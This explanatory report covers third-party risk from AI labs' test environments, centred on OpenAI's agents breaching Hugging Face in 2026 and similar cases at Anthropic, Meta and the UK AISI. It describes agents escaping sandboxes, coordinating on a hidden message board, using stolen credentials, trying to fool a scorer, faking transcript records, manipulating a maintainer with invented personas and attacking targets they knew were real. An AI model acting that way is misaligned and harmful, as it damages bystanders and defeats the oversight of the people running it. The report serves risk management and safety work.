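# Third-party and supply chain risk from AI developers and their research environments

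## What third-party risk is and where AI developers fit

Third-party risk management means selecting, checking, contracting with, monitoring and leaving outside suppliers in ways that limit the harm from their failures. Companies apply it to payroll firms, cloud hosts and software vendors, and now also to AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Like any vendor, a lab can fail its customers by leaking their data or going offline. In 2026 several labs disclosed a less usual kind of failure, in which models they were testing broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

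Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies, disclosed the best-known case on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A system of AI agents, which are AI models given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps, had broken into part of its production systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to learn whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

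This is awkward for third-party risk managers because they look mainly at the firms their company buys from, and OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer. Even a careful review of every Hugging Face supplier might have missed OpenAI, whose models broke in.

### The third-party risk cycle

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) describes third-party risk management stage by stage. Three US banking supervisors issued it in the Federal Register: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The guidance is meant for banks and is not binding even on them, but it covers the whole life of a relationship, and companies in other industries can follow the same stages.

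Before a bank signs up a vendor, it plans what the arrangement is for, what it will cost, which systems and confidential data the vendor would see, and how the bank would move the work elsewhere if it had to. It then does due diligence on the vendor's finances, experience, security programme, insurance, incident reporting and reliance on subcontractors. Some vendors will not answer, in which case the agencies advise the bank to record the gap, look for other evidence, add its own controls or consider another vendor. Next, the bank agrees a contract that covers audit rights, use of data and notice of breaches. It monitors the vendor while the relationship lasts and, when it leaves, ideally follows the exit plan it made at the start.

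No bank can do all this with equal care for every supplier, so the agencies tell banks to rank suppliers by criticality. An activity is critical if it would expose the bank to significant risk when the supplier falls short, or if it significantly affects customers, finances or operations. Some banks grade each supplier, while others identify their critical activities and then the suppliers that support them. Rankings are specific to each bank because an activity that is critical for one may not be for another.

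A supplier's own supplier is commonly called a fourth party, though the agencies use the term subcontractor. An AI lab can be a fourth party without the customer knowing it, because vendors often build other companies' AI into their services without saying so, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) warned company boards. Labs have suppliers too, so a testing contractor that a lab hires is a fourth party to every company that buys the lab's models directly.

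Outside banking, the standard US reference is *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-161. The current version includes updates to November 2024. It covers only cybersecurity, so its subject is narrower than that of the banking guidance, but any organisation can use it. It describes a programme that runs through all levels of an organisation, from overall strategy down to risk assessments of particular products and services, and includes a fillable questionnaire for scoping those assessments.

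In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a looser replacement for the 2023 banking guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the draft drops the idea of critical activities, says only that a list of suppliers "may be useful", and reserves the closest attention for relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of law or material financial harm. Comments are open until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 guidance stands until the agencies finish. The focus on disruption matters for AI labs because a lab whose test models break into someone else's servers may keep serving its own customers without interruption, as happened at OpenAI in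 July.

### Five relations to a lab

The cycle requires a company to know who its third parties are. When an AI lab is involved, that depends on which way money, data and access flow, and there are five possibilities.

| Relation to the lab | What connects the two | Where the company's records would show the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of its models | The company pays for model access and sends the lab prompts and data | Supplier list |
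| Host or supplier | The lab uses the company's storage, software or computing | Customer accounts |
| Integrator of its agents | The lab's agents can act on the company's code, data or systems | Supplier list and access logs |
| Testing contractor | The company tests the lab's models or reviews its tests | Customer accounts |
| Bystander | Nothing that either side agreed to | Nowhere |

Most vendor programmes focus on the suppliers a company buys from. In January 2026, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb put the share of businesses using AI in at least one function at 88%. That figure counts AI of every kind, so it gives only an upper limit on direct dependence on the labs. Indirect dependence is harder to see. Holland & Hart's *AI Vendor Risk* points out that a small number of companies supply the underlying models, so several of a company's vendors may rely on the same one and fail together.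 Hugging Face ran into a problem with depending on labs' products in July, when its staff asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the attack. The models refused to handle the attacker's commands, according to the research firm Forrester. The staff switched to an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, ran it on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 events in hours.

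Hugging Face is also the clearest example of a host. It had 18 million individual users and 200,000 enterprise clients in September 2026, when Nvidia announced that it was buying the company for $13 billion, according to Fortune (2026). JFrog, a software company, had a similar but less direct role. OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages, inside the environment where it tested models. OpenAI later found flaws in the program, reported them to JFrog and helped check the patches.

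Integrators give a lab's agents access to their own systems. Companies that use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, do this because the agent needs to read their code and run commands to work on their software. OpenAI recommends that they turn on a mode in which a second model reviews any step that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. Cleary Gottlieb notes that when an outside vendor runs the agent on its own infrastructure, the customer has little ability to monitor or constrain the agent and has to trust the vendor to do so. Hosts, suppliers, customers and integrators are all infrastructure partners when their systems and the lab's depend on each other.

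Testing contractors are fewer, and buyers rarely hear of them. After the July break-in, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the request to events between July 7 and July 13. METR and Redwood did not run the tests in question. A contractor that runs such tests on its own machines takes on much more risk, because a model that escaped would start from the contractor's network.

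The remaining third parties are bystanders, organisations harmed by a lab's model although they neither took part in the test nor agreed to it. Hugging Face was one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into the systems of a company that rented computing power from the cloud firm Modal Labs, and into somebody's account on a second service, which OpenAI did not name. Modal said that its own platform was not breached.

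The five relations overlap. Within one week, Hugging Face was a host to OpenAI, a user of commercial models, and a bystander to a test it knew nothing about. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and this, rather than its contract with OpenAI, seems to have drawn them. A company with the same files but no OpenAI account would have been just as attractive, so a list of contracts does not show all of a company's exposure.

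### Why labs test models with the safeguards off

When a lab sells a model, it adds production safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions to the model (the "system prompt"), and monitoring. The lab trains and tests models in its research environment, a separate set of computers and networks. Many of the production safeguards are missing there, some on purpose.

The reason for leaving out production filters is clearest in a cyber evaluation, which tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In July OpenAI was running one named ExploitGym. In its first statement on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) explained that it leaves the filters out to estimate a model's maximum cyber capability. With the filters on, a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill or that a filter stopped it from trying, and the lab could not tell which. It needs to know before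 release, because the answer determines how strong the product's safeguards have to be. OpenAI also found that its production filters would have flagged the model's answers in ExploitGym as unsafe, since the test measures the behaviour that the filters exist to stop.

The sandbox protects everyone else during such a test. It is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program or model from reaching anything outside it. OpenAI gave each test run its own container, a walled-off virtual workspace, and separately controlled the network around it to stop unauthorised outside traffic and let staff trace what a model did on the network. Agents need tools to show what they can do, so OpenAI's had a command line and a programming language, and could install software through an internal service. Some other workloads also needed limited web browsing. A sandbox for agents therefore has deliberate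 openings, and OpenAI wrote that it had balanced security and usefulness according to the threat as it then understood it. Forrester criticised the design for treating the boundary as reliable while the test pushed models to defeat obstacles. That criticism seems right, and OpenAI has since said that it needs stronger cyber protections during evaluations, which suggests that a lab can switch off the filters without giving up every other safeguard.

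After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software instead of the research set-up. OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through the reviewing model it offers to Codex users, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI is the company with the most interest in the result, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

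The models also differ from those customers use. The one that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never meant to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to a family that customers can buy, but in the tests it ran without the filters, and some agents could reason for far longer than any outside product allows. Even if a customer had tested GPT-5.6 thoroughly and correctly found the product well behaved, they would have learned almost nothing about what the same model might do in OpenAI's research environment.

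### What a questionnaire about the product leaves out

Companies do much of their vendor checking by questionnaire. The questions Holland & Hart recommends are typical of those an AI vendor now receives. They cover the usual topics of security, privacy and finances, along with where the training data came from, whether anyone can explain the model's outputs, how the vendor tests for bias, and how accurate the model is. None covers where the vendor tests its models or what those models could reach from there.

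If a customer had sent this questionnaire to OpenAI in June 2026, every answer could have been honest and satisfactory, and the July break-in would still have happened. Monitoring would not have helped either, because customers watch their data and whether the products work and are available, and OpenAI reported no effect on any of these.

The omission follows quite naturally from the rules. In the 2023 guidance the agencies say that due diligence should fit the specific activity that the supplier will perform, and they tell banks to consider whether an auditor's report or certificate covers that activity. A bank that buys a chatbot is buying a chatbot. A reviewer who sets the lab's research network aside as out of scope is doing the job as described. The OCC's newer framework for examining banks' own use of AI also starts from the use: according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory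 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners are to fit their work to how material each use is to the bank. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI in general.)

The 2023 text doesn't forbid a wider review, however. The agencies list a supplier's overall risk management, incident reporting and commitments to other parties among the things to check, and a determined reviewer could use any of these to examine a research environment. The agencies also deleted a line from their draft that would generally have excluded customers from the definition of a third party, so a bank in Hugging Face's position would have had grounds to put OpenAI on its list of third parties. The bank would then have faced the same problem of scope, because the activity to review would have been OpenAI's use of the hosting service.

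Some advisers have come close to addressing the gap. In January, Cleary Gottlieb told boards that buyers often cannot see into a vendor's "model training environments" and recommended asking for more visibility. Its concern was harm from outside the vendor, from attackers who might tamper with a model or extract data from it. Forrester, writing after July, considered harm from the vendor itself and advised companies to examine how AI vendors reduce safeguards, isolate models under test and disclose incidents. This is an analyst firm's opinion, with no record of results yet, and it is meant for buyers, who can decline to buy if the answers are poor. A host that wanted the same answers would have to ask its own customer, and the Modal customer whose system the agents reached had no reason to ask OpenAI anything.

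## How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face followed two months of smaller failures inside OpenAI. Three organisations have reconstructed it from different records. OpenAI used the logs of its research environment. Hugging Face used its own logs and some that it recovered from a machine the agents had taken over. It published the result in late July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood, draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The three accounts largely agree on what happened and when, but not on what the agents were trying to achieve.

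### Warnings from May to July

On May 8, during a training run, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent tried to get the files by attacking Artifactory, the package service, which was one of the few systems it could contact. The attack failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note there asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the package service as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned.

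On May 13, two months before the break-in, an agent that did have web access searched Hugging Face for the same missing file. It used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential (a password, key or access token that its owner has left where others can find it).

Agents first seriously breached containment on May 26, when they reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. Also on May 26, agents in a separate research job used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program on its servers. OpenAI has no evidence that this job was connected to the July break-in. But its agents were misusing Hugging Face users' accounts 46 days before they did serious harm there, and OpenAI's report contains no record of a warning to Hugging Face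 at the time.

OpenAI began training the model that would do most of the damage on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the developer Willison (2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The message board and the unauthorised route to the internet were both available while the model trained. OpenAI later found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for getting at answers or systems that were off limits, and that this kind of probing became more common as one of the training runs went on. These rewards in effect trained the model to do what it later did to Hugging Face.

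On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

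It ran for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and caused an outage late on July 4. When responders investigated on July 5, they found the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the service with a rebuilt version that blocked the route to administrator access. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on July 6 and resumed cyber tests on July 7.

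OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see how much the contact between agents mattered. But responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had seen it in May, so the company had the information and did not pass it to the leaders who needed it. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The need for one seems to have been clear even at the time, because by July 5 OpenAI knew that models under test had taken over a server that was supposed to help contain them. It restarted the tests two days later.

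### The break-in, July 8 to 13

The rebuilt service kept the agents off the internet for about two days. Just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC), agents got through it to the internet again, and by the end of that day they had set up new message boards.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and each agent was supposed to work alone. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

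The board made anything one agent discovered available to all of them. Some agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran.

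On July 9 the agents took over a program that a Modal customer was running and used it as a base from then on. On July 10 one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 an agent got a Hugging Face production server to return confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's own systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon left their other work and joined the attack. At 16:07 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

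Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated between July 9 and 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, which peak at 7,677 on Saturday, July 11, and fall to 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. These are minimum figures because they cover only the actions Hugging Face could recover. The total also includes the first two days, when the agents were still preparing. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

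Hugging Face's summary, as Schneier quotes it, calls the intruder "the agent", in the singular. Hundreds of agents working through one shared base apparently looked like a single attacker from the outside. Hugging Face's staff did not consider the individual weaknesses exotic. According to Willison's (2026) *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a note on the Hugging Face post of the same name, they thought that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that the main difference was speed.

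Part of the fall in activity after July 11 may have been luck. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but it thinks an outside process probably killed them, because they had shown no sign of expecting to run out of budget together. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the tests with Hugging Face, so if a process there did end those runs, it was not intended to stop the attack.

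The remaining agents copied Hugging Face source code early on July 13. Hugging Face locked them out later that day and contacted Modal to close off the base the agents were working from. Some of the agents mistook the lockout for a technical fault. One noted that a service seemed to be overloaded and that it would wait for the service to recover.

### What the agents took from Hugging Face

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, according to OpenAI, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, production databases, code storage and staff messaging, along with dozens of keys to services run by other companies.

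The effect on customers was much narrower. The agents read five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test of hacking skill. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted by Schneier, these were the only customer content the agents accessed. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches of the dataset server. The break-in affected no other customer models, datasets, packages or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site).

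OpenAI found that, besides reading private data, agents had used public Hugging Face repositories to move some of it. In one case an agent encrypted a private CyberGym archive before uploading it. In another, an agent running on GPT-5.6 put a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported that anyone else obtained the data.

The worst outcome for Hugging Face's customers would have been tampering with the software they download, which could have spread the intrusion to their own systems. The agents came fairly close to being able to do this. On July 13 they modified a private source code repository, proposed a code change and set off an automated run. The proposal was closed without becoming part of any release, and by July 16 Hugging Face had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

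The July 16 disclosure was less complete than the later accounts. Hugging Face reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials but did not mention source code, and it was still working out whether the agents had reached customer data. Such gaps are normal in a notice written three days after an attack ends, but a customer who read only that notice would have missed much of the damage.

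### Modal's customer and other account holders

The agents reached Hugging Face through people and companies with even less connection to the test. A Modal customer was running a CyberGym application that anyone on the internet could contact. From July 9 the agents had full control of the container it ran in, which they used to send requests to other services, publish results and share data with one another. On July 12 they used stolen credentials to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network. They also found that the container had access to an email account. One agent considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It then worried that this would be social engineering (deceiving a person to get into a system) and asked the other agents for consent. METR describes this as a case of ethical concerns holding the agents back.

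Modal's customer was a victim of the attack, but at first appeared to Hugging Face to be its source. The agents controlled this customer's container but did not compromise Modal's own platform, which was good for Modal's other customers. OpenAI lists what the agents did with the container but does not estimate the harm to the customer.

A second account belonged to a user of a software file storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents found the account's password or key in a public archive of leaked text. From July 9 to 13, they used the account to store stolen credentials and attack material, some of it aimed at OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond that one account.

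In an update on July 28, OpenAI said the agents had got into four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one as a relay, which matches Modal's customer, and one for storage, which matches the Organization 1 account. They only read data in the other two and did not use them against Hugging Face. OpenAI also said its models had got into "a few accounts" during other evaluations, but did not name the services. These figures exclude the Hugging Face users whose exposed credentials the agents picked up.

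OpenAI wrote that it was notifying the owners of the services. The owner of a service is not always the person whose account an agent used, so an account holder might have had to wait for the service to pass the message on. The update came 19 days after the agents first used the storage account. The most useful protection for an account holder would have been to find the exposed credential and cancel it before the agents found it.

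### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals. By July 13, two days after the first harm, its staff had shut the agents out. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. On July 16 it told the public about the break-in, said it had reported the matter to law enforcement, and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It did not know then who had run the agents or which model they used.

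OpenAI was still running ExploitGym when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison dates this contact to July 16; the later technical report gives July 17.) Just after noon on July 19, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment. Over the next few hours, agents in later runs read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring, and then took control of a cluster. Responders started shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face.

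OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that the attacks on them were linked on July 20, more or less by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from the storage account at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Its own investigation had also turned up the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies had been in contact about the incident on July 17 without realising that each had part of the evidence. OpenAI's monitoring did detect the attack on OpenAI, but the companies connected it to the attack on Hugging Face only by talking to each other.

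OpenAI disclosed its connection to the breach on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The delays look different depending on where one starts counting.

| Date | Event | Days until OpenAI made the link on July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package service | 55 |
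| June 27 | Security alert; staff let the test continue | 23 |
| July 5 | Responders find the administrator-level compromise | 15 |
| July 11 | First harm to Hugging Face | 9 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 4 |

OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began. By then, OpenAI had had evidence for 55 days that its agents could get out, but the break-in had not yet happened during the first 46, so the nine-day figure is the better measure of how slowly it detected harm to someone else. For most of those nine days, Hugging Face was investigating an attacker it could not identify.

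OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI tested its own monitor on a known case, but the claim may well be right. It is only partly relevant, though, because the people who reviewed the June 27 alert, 14 days before the first harm, correctly identified the test that was causing the trouble and still let it run. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause any flagged activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes, which addresses that problem more directly than an earlier alert would.

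### What the agents were looking for

An ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. Some tasks seem impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they were allowed to work, the more likely they were to use the message board. OpenAI and METR agree that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on these tasks.

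OpenAI wrote in July that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and its August report says they were looking for solutions online. Hugging Face, which had to infer the motive from outside, also concluded that the agents had come to steal the answers. The five datasets fit this explanation, since they seemed to contain challenges and solutions.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that marks the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it because they believed, based on the published ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would help them learn how the scorer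 worked and how to fool it.

METR's understanding is that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents were mistaken and could have submitted their flags for full marks. If METR is right, the agents broke into Hugging Face largely to get around a rule that OpenAI was not enforcing.

METR also looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. These numbers are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the agents and METR had little time to check its work. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading picture. The two motives also overlap, because an agent might want a record of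 a solution to see how the scorer had treated it.

The transcripts are also less reliable as evidence because the agents were trying to falsify them. About 7% contained at least one faked record of an action. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and METR thinks large-scale tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

METR's explanation still seems better. METR had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not, and its argument does not depend on the percentages. Many of the agents already had the flags and were confident that their task was impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal.

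The agents also knew they were not supposed to be doing this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. METR did find one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another that kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

The disagreement over motive affects how many other companies should consider themselves possible targets. If the agents were only looking for answers, the risk is limited to companies that store test material, which most businesses do not. METR's sample of 100 agents suggests a wider group, since 66 also showed an interest in obtaining infrastructure or credentials in general, and 44 were partly just exploring. One of the leading agents on the board sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's machines were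 running the programs that agents are told to attack in ExploitGym. METR found no good reason for this suspicion, and the agents found no connection. A company that holds nothing of interest to a model under test could still become a target if the model wrongly guesses that it does.

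## Other tests that reached outsiders, and the contractor several labs shared

On July 21, OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It found that its models had broken into outside organisations four times, the earliest in January 2026. Within weeks, Meta, OpenAI and a UK government testing body disclosed cases of their own. In all but the British case, the models were running in test environments from the same contractor, Irregular.

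### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins in which Claude models attacked real companies. In each one, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and it had found the three break-ins by the second day. It published the report on July 30, a week after the search began.

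In Anthropic's view, Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website's address, and in four runs the model broke into the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

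The earliest of these three cases dated from April, so about three months passed before Anthropic noticed. It then told Irregular and tried to contact the three victims on July 27. It reached two, and neither had detected anything.

The January break-in took longer to find. In July, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, but the agent missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR. In that batch, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has published little about the harm, but a short summary by the security site OffSeq mentions stored passwords, altered account settings and personal data.

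Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is much better evidence than the July search, though it still depends on one Anthropic model judging the conduct of others. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors had mistaken the PyPI attack for a simulation because of Mythos 5's written reasoning, although the wider search did catch the attack.

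### How Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic's September 9 report on the four incidents said that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report had mentioned access to data but no deletion. The difference matters to the affected companies because copied data and deleted records require different responses.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which it said had believed everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.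 The internal research model had looked better in July because it stopped on its own, but it kept going in most of the reruns.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to "biased reasoning", in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results carry over to the real world, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. Even so, buyers should not assume that closing the internet connection solved the problem.

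### One contractor, several labs

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv company whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to ComplexDiscovery, it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, which makes it far smaller than the labs it serves.

On July 29, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular about the Claude break-ins, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on August 4 without saying when the test took place. The models had again been told that they had no internet access, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real website. A model broke into the site, then found credentials and used them to operate it. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. The case is so similar to that of Opus 4.7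 that both labs' models may have attacked the same website, though neither lab has named the site.

Meta disclosed its incident the week after Anthropic did. ComplexDiscovery cites an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the same problem with the test environment caused Meta's incident. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's model, like the others, got onto the internet and compromised an outside organisation.

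In a blog post reported by CyberScoop, Irregular said that internet access "was unintentionally made available" and had led some models to take offensive action in the real world. Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no "current open issues". That seems accurate but not very reassuring, because the connection was open during tests as early as January, and apparently neither Irregular nor any of the three labs noticed until late July. Not all the past harm had come to light when Irregular made its statement, since Anthropic disclosed the January break-in a month later.

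Irregular is a fourth party to a company that buys Claude, and checking Anthropic itself would not have revealed the problem. In April, the month of the earliest break-in in the July report, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. An auditor might well have been impressed, but the effort concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, and the break-ins started on Irregular's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the gap: "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all."

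Buying from several labs does not remove this risk either. A customer that left Anthropic over the July report and moved to OpenAI or Meta would have moved to another of Irregular's clients. The three labs' cases are also weaker evidence about the individual labs than they look. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, groups them together, which seems right for the environment's failure. Counting them as three independent containment failures would overstate how much is known about how often labs fail.

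One advantage of sharing a contractor is that warnings travel quickly. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI had published the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI heard about its own case within two days of Anthropic telling Irregular. Labs would not necessarily be safer if they did all their testing themselves, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own research environment. But labs have reason to check a shared tester more carefully than an ordinary supplier, because its mistakes can affect several labs at once.

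### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes a test in which AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the labs' filters against hacking.

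AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and were directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

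Agents also used what other agents had left behind. One posted messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the accounts and files it described. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. So when a tester runs several labs' models, one lab's model can build on the misconduct of another lab's model, which neither lab could have predicted from its own tests.

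AISI discovered the activity quickly compared with the other cases. The activity began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI took longer to tell the labs; OpenAI says it heard from AISI on August 3. AISI told GitHub before publishing and has contacted others affected.

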